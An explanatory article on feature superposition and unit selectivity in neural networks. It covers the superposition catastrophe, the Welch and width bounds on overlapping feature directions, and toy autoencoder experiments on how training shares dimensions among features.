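# Does limited capacity make neural networks share units between features?

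## Selective units, shared codes and three meanings of a full network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple elements, called units or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activity. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to what the builders want. Nobody assigns meanings to the units in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, so what those units represent is a by-product of training.

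A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a colour, a letter or the presence of a face. Training can produce a network with a separate unit for each feature, or one in which every feature is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many features. Does limited capacity push networks toward sharing units?

Psychologists who model short-term memory came to this question through research on the brain. In 1969, Gross and colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's temporal cortex that responded selectively to images of hands, and dozens of studies have since reported similar cells (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*). The psychologists wanted to know what such cells are good for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) came to the question through interpretability, the study of what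 goes on inside trained networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they asked why some units match a single clear feature while others do not, and why clean matches seem so rare in large language models.

### Selectivity and sparseness

In a local code, each item has its own unit or small set of units. The encyclopedia article *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) compares this to a keyboard on which each key stands for one character. Such a code is easy to read, and the items do not interfere with one another in memory. But N binary units can represent at most N items, and nothing learned about one item carries over to a similar one. A dense distributed code uses every combination of on and off, so N units can represent 2^N items, which for ten units is 1,024 instead of ten. Reading a dense code requires looking at the whole layer, and the layer can hold only one pattern at a time.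 Sparse codes, in which each item activates a small share of the units, lie between these extremes.

Sparseness is a property of the response to one input: the share of units that are active. Selectivity is a property of one unit, and depends on which inputs drive it. A selective unit is one whose activity separates a single item or feature from all the others tested; psychologists also call it a localist unit. An invented layer of six units shows how far apart the two properties can lie (1 means active):

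| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Share of units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 |
| face | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/6 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/6 |
| Share of items that drive the unit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |

The item "hand" activates half the layer, so its representation is not sparse. Yet units 1, 2 and 3 are all selective, and activity in any one of them identifies the item. "Face" activates only one unit, the sparsest representation possible, but that unit is the least selective of the six.

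For on-off units, as Foldiak and Endres point out, average sparseness and average selectivity are the same number, because both are the number of ones in the table divided by the number of cells (here 8 of 24). An experimenter who wants to know whether a layer contains selective units therefore has to examine each unit separately. The answer also depends on the items tested. Unit 5 is selective for "boat" among these four words, but it might also respond to a fifth word.

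### The superposition catastrophe

So far only one item has been active at a time, but coloured shapes show what can go wrong with two. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, compares neural codes using coloured shapes borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. A simplified version has two colours and two shapes, which give four possible objects. A shared code can represent these objects with one unit each for red, blue, circle and square. A selective code can instead use one unit for each object.

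| Active objects | Shared code (red, blue, circle, square) | Selective code (one unit per object) |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| blue square | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| red square | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 |
| blue circle | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
| red circle and blue square | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| red square and blue circle | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Under the shared code, each object alone has its own pattern, but two different pairs add up to the same blend, so no later layer can tell which pair was present. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. It does not arise under the selective code, however many objects are present. The University of Bristol's 2014 press release *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* makes the same point with names: if one unit codes for RACHEL, another for MONICA and another for JOEY, all three can be active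 together and it is still clear who is present.

Bowers and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg for the name. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (von der Malsburg, 1994), a reprint of a 1981 report, he attributed the problem to the assumption that cells represent things only by their levels of activity. Those levels show which cells are active but not which of them belong to the same object. He proposed solving this with timing rather than selective units. Cells represent the same object when their signals are correlated from moment to moment, and different objects when they fire out of step.

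Some distributed codes avoid the ambiguity. Suppose the patterns for the four objects, in the order of the table, are 1100, 1010, 1001 and 0111. No unit is selective, since each responds to two or three of the objects, but all six pairs give different sums: the red circle with the blue square gives 2110, and the red square with the blue circle gives 1112. The four patterns are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so the sum determines exactly which objects are present. This works only if the units can pass on the full sum. If a unit can only be on or off, three of the six pairs give 1111 and can't be told apart.

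The argument for selectivity is therefore about convenience and likelihood, and its proponents present it that way. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) claim only that blends of nonselective codes are often ambiguous. Only experiments can show whether training finds the selective solution or one of the others.

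### Superposition in the newer sense

Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition in a different sense, to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with m units has m dimensions, because its activities are m numbers that fix a point in m-dimensional space. In many networks a feature seems to correspond to a direction in that space, and when the feature is active, it moves the point along that direction. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, an error in reading one feature that comes from other features on the same units or directions.

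The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder, a procedure that reconstructs the features from the activities, must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The second condition matters because a hundred directions can easily fit in a plane, but this is useful only if the features can still be recovered.

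An example from their survey has three features in a layer of two units, with directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the decoder measures how far the point lies along that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero, using a function called ReLU that is standard in modern networks. If one feature is active at strength 1, the decoder gets 1 for it and −1/2 for each of the others, and the negative values become zero, so all three features are recovered without error. If two features are active at strength 1, they interfere with each other, and the decoder gets 1/2 for both. If all three are active at equal strength, their effects cancel and the point sits where it would if none were active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

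Superposition is a way of storing features and describes the network's directions regardless of the input, whereas a superposition catastrophe is an ambiguity that can arise when several patterns are active together. The code with units for red, blue, circle and square is open to the catastrophe even though it has no superposition, since it has four units for four features. The three spokes are in superposition, but they cause no confusion when one feature is active at a time, and the catastrophe occurs only at the highest load.

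### Overlap and alignment

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, mentions units in vision networks that respond to both poetry and dice. Such a unit does not prove that features are interfering with each other, as a rotation shows.

Suppose two features with values f₁ and f₂ each have their own unit. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first unit's activity becomes (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each unit now responds to both features, so both units look polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and no information is lost. Adding the two activities and dividing by √2 gives back exactly f₁, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives back exactly f₂. Olah calls this a trivial sense in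 which a representation can count as distributed.

Whether feature directions overlap is therefore a separate question from whether they line up with units. In a layer without an activation function, the alignment is arbitrary, because rotating the activities and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. When each unit passes its sum through its own nonlinear function, the unit directions become special and form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This can encourage features to line up with units, but does not guarantee it.

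*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes further ways in which a unit can mix features without superposition. One unit may represent a weighted combination of two features that usually occur together. Training may also stop at a solution that works well enough but still mixes features somewhat. In other cases, the task itself may call for mixing. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y, since a quarter of the difference between those squares is xy. Its units respond to sums and differences, so an observer who varied x and y one at a time would find every unit polysemantic, even though the network has four units for only two inputs. The note acknowledges that it does not demonstrate such cases in real models, and its author expects superposition to account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity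 observed. Even so, an experiment that measures only how units respond does not measure overlap.

### Three ways to run out of room

Four quantities describe how full a network is. The number of features is d, and the layer's width, or number of units, is m. The load, k, is the number of features or items that are active, or that the network must hold, at once. Vocabulary size is the number of different items the network trains on, regardless of how many it holds at once.

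The recurrent networks of Bowers and colleagues, which took in a list of words one at a time and then reproduced it, show that these numbers can vary independently. The hidden layer had 200 units, the vocabulary was either 30 or 300 words, and the lists ran from one word to nine. A longer list raises k without changing the vocabulary or m. Each word consisted of three speech sounds from a set of 30, so the value of d depends on whether one counts words or sounds as the features. With the larger vocabulary, the hidden layer has too few units to give each word its own, but more than enough to give each sound its own.

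"Limited capacity" can mean at least three things. One is that there are too many features for the width, with d greater than m. Work on superposition studies this kind of scarcity, but even there the word "capacity" is ambiguous. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity, including the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives.

A network may instead have to represent too many items at once, so that k is high even though d is modest. Gaskell examined this limit in models of speech perception, where the opening sounds of a word may briefly activate the meanings of hundreds of candidate words. He argued that a distributed network can represent only a strictly limited number of patterns in parallel.

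A network may also have too few units to compute the task, even if it has enough to store the features. Multiplying x and y involves only two features, but each ReLU unit adds one bend to the approximation, and a good approximation needs several. Removing units from a hidden layer may tighten both this limit and the limit on stored features, which makes the result hard to attribute to either.

The number of features a network can store also falls as the load rises. Olah observes that m on-off units can store either m features that combine freely or, if no two occur together, a number of items that grows exponentially with m. Sparse features, which are rarely active, fall between these cases and leave some combinations unused, which makes room for more features.

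The two lines of research make opposite predictions. Elhage and colleagues predict that scarcity favours sharing. A layer that keeps all its features at right angles can represent only m of them and must drop the rest. Overlapping directions let it keep more features, but those features interfere with one another, which does little harm when they are rarely active together. Bowers and colleagues (2014), by contrast, predict that load favours selectivity. With a vocabulary of 300 words, a network must be able to tell apart 44,850 possible pairs and far more sets of six, and selective units can do this for sets of any size.

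The conflict is narrower than it looks, since the scarcity argument already takes load into account: overlap does more harm when features are often active together. But a layer can avoid overlap and still have no selective units, as the 45-degree rotation shows, so the prediction about load needs a further reason for features to line up with units. The conflict remains when a narrow layer carries a heavy load. A layer of 200 units cannot give each of 300 words its own unit. It could easily fit a unit for each speech sound, but two words held at once would then blend, as the coloured shapes do, unless order or timing linked the sounds of each word.

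## What the mathematics says about sharing a fixed width

The simplest layer that is too narrow for its features has one unit and two features. It is small enough to work out by hand, and it shows why limited width can favour sharing and why a heavy load makes sharing less favourable.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose each of two features is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). Shi and colleagues compare two codes. The dedicated code sets the unit's activity h equal to the first feature, f₁, and drops the second, f₂. The decoder recovers f₁ perfectly and always outputs 0 for f₂. It is wrong by 1 whenever f₂ is on, so the expected squared error is p.

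The other code stores the features in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is on, h is 1 or −1 and both readings are correct. The decoder fails only when both features are on, because they cancel, so h and both readings are 0. This happens with probability p² and gives an error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total error is 2p².

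Sharing therefore has the lower error when 2p² is less than p, that is, when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the dedicated code has an error of 0.1 and the opposed code has an error of 0.02. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. The dedicated code fails whenever one particular feature is on, while the opposed code fails only when both features are on at once, which becomes rare much faster as p falls.

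The crossover at 1/2 depends on what the decoder outputs for features it can't recover. Shi and colleagues note that the mean is a better estimate of a dropped feature than zero. Using the mean, p, lowers the dedicated code's error to p(1 − p) and moves the crossover to 1/3. But the opposed code's decoder can also reduce its error, by outputting a small positive value when h is 0. If both decoders use the best estimates, the opposed code again has the lower error for every p below 1/2.

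With a linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add a constant, the advantage disappears. The two features contribute equally to the variation in h, so the best linear decoder explains exactly half the variance of each, however rare they are. When only f₁ is on, it assigns half of h to f₁ and minus half to f₂. Its total error is p(1 − p), the same as for a dedicated code that stores one feature and uses the mean for the other. The ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01.

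Elhage and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of features by sorting inputs by how many features are active. When features are rare, inputs with one active feature account for most of the error. On those inputs, a ReLU removes all negative interference. On inputs with several active features, their interference adds up and can also distort the active features themselves. In a linear model, even a single active feature causes errors in other features, and representing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile.

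### Three features in a plane

Three features can share two units by using the directions described earlier, which are 120 degrees apart. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is −1/2 for every pair. With a ReLU decoder, this code fails only when more than one feature is active at once, as does the code that uses two opposite directions.

Three codes are now worth comparing. The layer can drop one feature and give the others a dimension each, with an error of p. It can give one feature its own dimension and store the other two in opposite directions, with an error of 2p². The third option is the triangle. For on-off features, its error is 1/2 when exactly two are on, since the decoder reads both at half strength, and 3 when all three are on and cancel. This averages to 1.5p²(1 + p). The table gives the expected total error for each code,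 assuming the decoder does no hedging.

| Probability p that a feature is on | Drop one feature | One dedicated, two opposed | Three at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0165 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.336 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.864 |

Only the load changes from row to row; the number of features and the width stay fixed. As the load rises, the best code shares less. The triangle is best for p below 1/3, the opposed pair for p between 1/3 and 1/2, and dropping a feature for p above 1/2.

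Some of the triangle's errors come from the decoder rather than the code. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* by assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. A dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point in the plane, so no decoder can distinguish them. But if at most two components are active and none is negative, each point corresponds to only one combination of components.

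A ReLU decoder can still miss a weak colour when a stronger one is active. Suppose red has strength 1 and green has strength 0.4. The reading for red is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the reading for green is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero, even though the point in the plane still determines green's value. A slower decoder can recover it. Because the three directions add up to zero, two sets of colour strengths give the same point only if they differ by an equal amount in all three colours. A decoder that chooses the set with the smallest total therefore subtracts equal amounts from all three until one reaches zero, and the result is correct whenever at most two colours were active. This is a small case of sparse optimisation, a search for the fewest features that would produce the observed activities.

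### How much overlap is unavoidable

Both small codes have as little overlap as possible. Suppose d features have directions of length 1 in a layer of m units, with d greater than m. The squared overlaps between different features, counting each pair twice, sum to at least d(d − m)/m.

The proof given by Shi and colleagues uses the d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the overlap of feature i with feature j. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to d. A matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along certain directions, always have the same sum as its diagonal, so they also add up to d. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because all the feature directions lie in m dimensions. If m numbers add up to d, their squares add up to at least d²/m, the value they reach when all are equal. Because the matrix is symmetric, its squared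 entries have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues, so that sum is at least d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the squared overlaps between different features.

For two features on one unit, the bound is 2. The opposed code meets it exactly because its overlap of −1 is squared and counted twice. For three features on two units, the bound is 1.5, which is six times the square of −1/2.

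Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap is at least as large as the average, so at least one pair must have an overlap of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) in absolute value. This is the Welch bound. Equality requires every pair to overlap by the same amount, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain, and the directions to be spread evenly over the space.

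In a layer of 200 units, the Welch bound is 0.041 for 300 features, 0.068 for 3,000 and 0.071 for a million. It never exceeds 1/√200, or about 0.071. In real arrangements of very many directions, the largest overlap is somewhat above the bound. For d random directions in a layer of m units, it grows roughly as √(log d / m), which is still very slow as d increases.

Overlap between stored features does not always produce errors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction along which a layer stores a feature from the direction along which a decoder reads it. Suppose a layer with two units stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). These directions overlap, but a decoder can read both features without error if it takes the first unit's activity minus the second's as "cat", and the second's activity as "happy". Interference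 arises when one feature's reading direction overlaps with another feature's storage direction.

Tilting the reading directions removes all interference only if there are no more features than units. When d features share a smaller number of units, m, Shi and colleagues show that a linear decoder's total error is at least d − m times the variance of one feature, if the features are independent and have equal variance. The decoder can therefore explain at most m/d of the variance on average. With two features on one unit, this limit is one half, as calculated above.

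### How the required width grows with load

Each reading includes interference from all the active features. If k features are active and every overlap is at most μ, the interference is at most about kμ. Keeping it below a tolerance ε in every case requires μ to be around ε/k. The worst overlap between random directions is near √(log d / m), so the width m has to be about k² log d / ε².

Garg and colleagues make the argument precise by proving that, for a fixed tolerance, a width of order k² log d is enough for one linear decoder to read every combination of at most k active features. They also prove that when k is small compared with d, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k), so no arrangement can do much better. This lower bound holds even with tilted reading directions. If the features are on-off and the decoder only has to tell which are on, it also holds for decoders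 that add a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU.

Decoding by sparse optimisation needs less width than linear decoding. A classical result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to exactly recover any combination of k active features out of d. However, the decoder has to solve a new search problem for each input, whereas a linear decoder applies the same weights every time.

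Part of the difference comes from requiring the decoder to work for every combination of active features. The bound kμ covers the worst case, in which all the interference pushes in the same direction. Usually some of it is positive and some negative, so the total grows only as √k. Vompa's preprint *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) proves that for any fixed set of active features and randomly chosen directions, a width of order k log d is enough for one linear decoder to succeed with high probability. His simulations, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, agree closely with the predicted failure rates when failures are rare, but they use random directions rather than trained ones. For the ReLU decoder with on-off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues similarly prove recovery of every combination for loads up to about √m, using specially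 arranged directions, and recovery of most random combinations for average loads up to about m/log d.

The next table evaluates the formulas for a million features, using natural logarithms. The formulas omit constants, so the entries show how requirements grow, not how many units are actually required.

| Load k | Linear decoder, every combination: k² log d | Linear decoder, most combinations: k log d | Sparse optimisation: k log(d/k) |
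|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 55 | 28 | 26 |
| 5 | 345 | 69 | 61 |
| 10 | 1,382 | 138 | 115 |
| 20 | 5,526 | 276 | 216 |

The constants are large. With a tolerance of 1/2, which is enough to tell on from off, the construction in Garg and colleagues' proof uses about 16k² log d units, or roughly 22,000 for a load of ten. Vompa's bound for the same load and tolerance is about 1,500 units if the decoder may fail 1% of the time. Even with 22,000 units, there are about 45 features per unit.

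In all three columns, the required width grows slowly with the total number of features, d, and much faster with the number active at once, k. Increasing d from a thousand to a million doubles k² log d, while doubling k quadruples it. In the column for most combinations, the same increase in d raises the required width no more than doubling k does.

These results are consistent with the limit of m/d on explained variance. With 22,000 units and a million features, a linear decoder can explain only about 2% of the variance, even though the guarantee puts every reading within 1/2 of its true value. If ten features are on, the other 999,990 readings should be zero, and the small errors on them add up to far more than the ten signals. A threshold at 1/2 removes those errors, much as the ReLU does in the layer with one unit. A low score for a linear decoder is therefore weak evidence that a feature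 is missing from a layer.

For a fixed width, a higher load k weakens the case for sharing units, while a larger number of features d strengthens it, because the width needed to fit them rises only with the logarithm of d. When the load is too high, the theory's remedy is to store fewer features with less overlap. If a task requires all the features, the layer needs more units or a better decoder.

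The number of features, d, is easy to confuse with the number on at once, k. If each feature is on with probability p, an average of dp features are on at once. At p = 0.01, going from 100 features to 1,000 raises that average from 1 to 10. An experimenter who adds features without making each one rarer therefore changes both d and k.

### Computing needs more width than storing

So far the layer has only had to preserve the features it receives, but hidden layers usually also have to compute new ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) covers the case where the new features are ANDs, meaning each output is on when two particular inputs are both on. The network receives its inputs in superposition and must produce its outputs in superposition too.

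The lower bound comes from counting. If a network design can perform any task from a large family, depending on how its weights are set, then each task needs a different setting, and the weights must contain enough bits to tell all the tasks apart. With c outputs to compute, there are c! orderings of the outputs alone, and specifying one takes about c log c bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of m units, each layer with about m² weights of fixed precision, can store a number of bits proportional to m². So m must be at least of order √(c log c). The bound has the same order if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of the relevant inputs.

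Ignoring constants again, computing a million outputs takes at least √(c log c), or about 3,700, units, while storing a million features of which one is active takes about 14. Equivalently, m units can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. This is more than m, so sharing is still worthwhile, but m units cannot compute the exponentially many features they can store.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, with a width of order √c log c. In its simplest part, each output has its own randomly chosen set of units, and both of its inputs feed that set. Each unit has a bias of −1, so it receives 2 − 1 = 1 and becomes active if both inputs are on, but receives zero if only one is. Every unit belongs to the sets of many outputs, so the inputs of other outputs can also activate some units in a set. The network averages over each output's set to dilute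 this stray activity and then removes the rest with a threshold. This works when each input feeds only a few outputs; inputs that feed many need a different scheme.

The construction assumes that at most two inputs are on. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log d. The k·2ᵏ part is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten, so additional active inputs increase the required width even more here than they do for storage. But this factor applies to one particular construction, and a better one may exist.

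The lower bound applies only to a design that can take on every task in the family. A network built for one fixed task can be smaller. Shi and colleagues give the example of a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes all the pairwise ANDs of d inputs in superposition. For a fixed load, its width grows roughly as √d, although it has d(d − 1)/2 outputs. The counting argument does not apply here because the weights do not have to distinguish this task from others.

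### Selective units and trained networks

None of the storage bounds predicts how selective the units will be, because they depend only on the lengths and overlaps of the feature directions. Rotating the whole layer, as in the 45-degree rotation of two features, preserves both but can change how selective the units are.

A layer of 200 units could represent 300 features by giving 100 of them a unit each and having the other 200 share the remaining 100 units, two to a unit, with opposite signs. The total squared overlap is then 200, not far above the minimum of 150, and half the units respond to only one feature. A rotation can spread every feature over many units without changing the overlaps. An experimenter who recorded from single units would describe the original and rotated layers in opposite ways, although they are equally good by the standards of the storage theory.

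The equivalence fails once each unit passes its activity through its own nonlinear function. A ReLU unit's output, for instance, cannot be negative, so the unit cannot represent an opposed pair by itself. Adler and Shavit's construction uses ReLU units and assigns each output to a set of units rather than to one. It shows that a network can compute with heavily shared units, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce them rather than selective ones.

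The bounds also describe only what is possible, and a trained network may learn a worse code than the best available. When Elhage and colleagues trained layers with only two hidden dimensions, they often got suboptimal arrangements and had to repeat the training and keep the best result.

Networks can also share units between features when they have at least as many units as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on how this can happen. Random starting weights can happen to favour the same unit for several features, and a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep those features on that unit. A unit that responds to several features is therefore not enough to show that the network had too few units.

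## Experiments on small networks trained with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted to find out which codes training actually produces. They built networks small enough to inspect every weight and trained them on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

### An autoencoder with a narrow middle

Their main network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Each input is a list of d feature values. A feature is 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features are independent of one another. The network processes the list in three steps:

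1. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of m weights. The network multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results, which gives the activities of the m hidden units.
2. The network reads each feature along its own direction. The readout is tied, meaning that it uses the same weights as the first step.
3. The network adds a bias, a constant that training sets separately for each feature, and applies a ReLU.

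If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, the output is ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where f is the vector of feature values and b is the bias. For a feature that the network has dropped, a positive bias sets the output to the feature's average value. For a stored feature, a slightly negative bias pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

Training minimises the sum over features of I(f − f′)², where f is a feature's value, f′ is the network's output for it, and I is its importance. Errors on more important features therefore add more to the sum. For instance, a floppy-ear detector matters a great deal for sorting dogs by breed, while many other features hardly matter for that task.

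The experimenters kept d and m fixed and trained new networks at different values of p. This changes the load, which averages dp, without changing the number of features or the width. With five features of different importance and two hidden units, training gave these results:

| Probability p that a feature is active | Average number active | What the network stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | The two most important features, at right angles |
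| 0.2 | 1 | The four most important features, as two opposed pairs |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | All five features, as a pentagon |

Without the final ReLU, a network stores only the m most important features at every value of p. In networks with 20 features and five units, sharing began among the less important features and reached the most important ones last. Networks with 80 features and 20 units behaved similarly.

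The changes between arrangements are abrupt. To map them, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one unit. They varied p from 1 down to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. At each setting they trained ten networks, threw out the worst and averaged the rest. Their map, which they call a phase diagram, has three regions: the second feature is dropped, has the unit to itself, or shares it with the first feature, with the two stored in opposite directions. Each arrangement has its own expected error, like those worked out earlier for on-off features. Where two error curves cross, the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. The lowest possible error is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly.

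Features that are often active can be an exception. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the original paper, for a network without biases. If two such features are both important, the best code can give them the same direction, with a weight of about 1/√2 each. Both outputs are then the average of the two features, (f₁ + f₂)/2. If both features are always active, the expected total error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for storing one feature and outputting 0 for the other. A bias removes this advantage, because a network that stores one feature and outputs the other's mean also has an error of 1/12.

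When features are always active (p = 1), a network gives some features dedicated dimensions and leaves out the rest only if the features differ in importance. If they are equally important, there is no advantage to storing some rather than others, and Elhage and colleagues note that training then stores features along arbitrary directions.

### Fractions of a dimension

Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

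Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the dot stands for the overlap of two directions and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. In an opposed pair of directions of length 1, each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the triangle, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

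The capacities add up to 1 in the pair and 2 in the triangle, which is the number of dimensions each arrangement occupies. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that the total cannot exceed the width m.

Elhage and colleagues measured capacity, which they call dimensionality, in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 units. As they lowered p, the capacities clustered at a few fractions instead of falling smoothly. Besides 1/2 and 2/3, these included 3/4 for tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for twisted cubes (eight features in three dimensions). Over a wide range of p, opposed pairs were the most common arrangement and the average capacity stayed near 1/2.

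Larger arrangements often split into smaller groups at right angles to one another. Five features in three dimensions, for example, form a triangle and a separate pair pointing in opposite directions. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each in the pair gets 1/2, for a total of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. The split limits interference because each feature overlaps with only one or two others. Doubling the width doubled the number of features stored. The number of features in the input made little difference as long as it was much larger than the width. The number of features per dimension therefore depended on how often the features were active. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are at least partly a peculiarity of this model.

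Because the capacity formula squares the overlap between features, two features have a capacity of 1/2 each whether they point in opposite directions or the same one, although a ReLU can separate only the opposed pair. Like the storage bounds, capacity also does not show whether any unit is selective.

### Which features share and which are left out

Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a network should divide its capacity in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to output the sum of the squared features, with each square multiplied by that feature's importance v. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results and a bias.

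With enough units, each unit could square one feature. If two features share a unit with weights a and b, the unit computes (af₁ + bf₂)² = a²f₁² + b²f₂² + 2abf₁f₂. The last term is interference, which is zero unless both features are active.

The outcome depends on the features' kurtosis, κ, which is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average second power. Features that are rarely active have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, κ is 1.8/p, which gives 1.8 for a feature that is always active, 9 at p = 0.2 and 180 at p = 0.01. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

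The allocation rule is to give each bit of capacity to the feature where it reduces the loss most. Scherlis and colleagues' formulas imply that, for a feature with importance v and capacity C, a little more capacity reduces the loss at the rate

2[(κ − 1)v / ((κ − 3)C + 2)]²

If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with C, so each addition of capacity helps less than the one before. Capacity goes to the most important feature until a less important one would benefit equally, and the two then share it. If κ is below 3, the denominator shrinks as C grows, so each addition helps more than the one before. Splitting a dimension is then wasteful, and the m most important features get one dimension each.

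Here is the best division for an invented case with four features and two units:

| Importance v | Capacity at p = 1 (κ = 1.8) | Capacity at p = 0.2 (κ = 9) | Capacity at p = 0.01 (κ = 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

All three outcomes occur in the middle case. The two features that share a dimension would each gain from more capacity at a rate of 2. The most important feature would gain at a rate of 2.88, but it already has a full dimension and cannot use more. The least important would gain at a rate of only 1.28, so it gets nothing. When features are very rare, capacity is nearly proportional to importance, and all four features share dimensions.

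Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with six features and three units, using several activation functions, and found phase diagrams that broadly matched their theory. If five of the six features are equally important and the sixth is at least 2.5 times as important, the sixth gets a full dimension no matter how rare the features are. But Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold of 3 is specific to this task and loss. The geometry also differs from the autoencoder's, since the features that share dimensions form one large group instead of pairs and polygons.

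### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent. Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders on features that were always active together, though with unrelated values, and found that training put these features at close to right angles where possible. In a network with ten hidden units and 20 features, split into two such sets of ten, the features within each set ended up nearly at right angles. They overlapped instead with features in the other set, which were much less often active at the same time. When features were mutually exclusive, training put them in opposite directions.

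With three linked pairs and only two units, the network did not have room to keep partners at right angles. When p was below about 0.05, training put the partners side by side. As p rose, one pair after another collapsed onto a single direction, so the network kept the sum of the two features but not their difference. Above about 0.25, all three pairs had collapsed.

Losing the difference between two features does not matter if they rise and fall together. If two features always have the same value and each has a weight of 1/√2 on a single unit, the reading for either one is (f₁ + f₂)/2, as in McGrath's exception. Here the reading is exactly right, and half of it comes from the other feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference and argue that earlier toy models missed it because their features were too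 independent.

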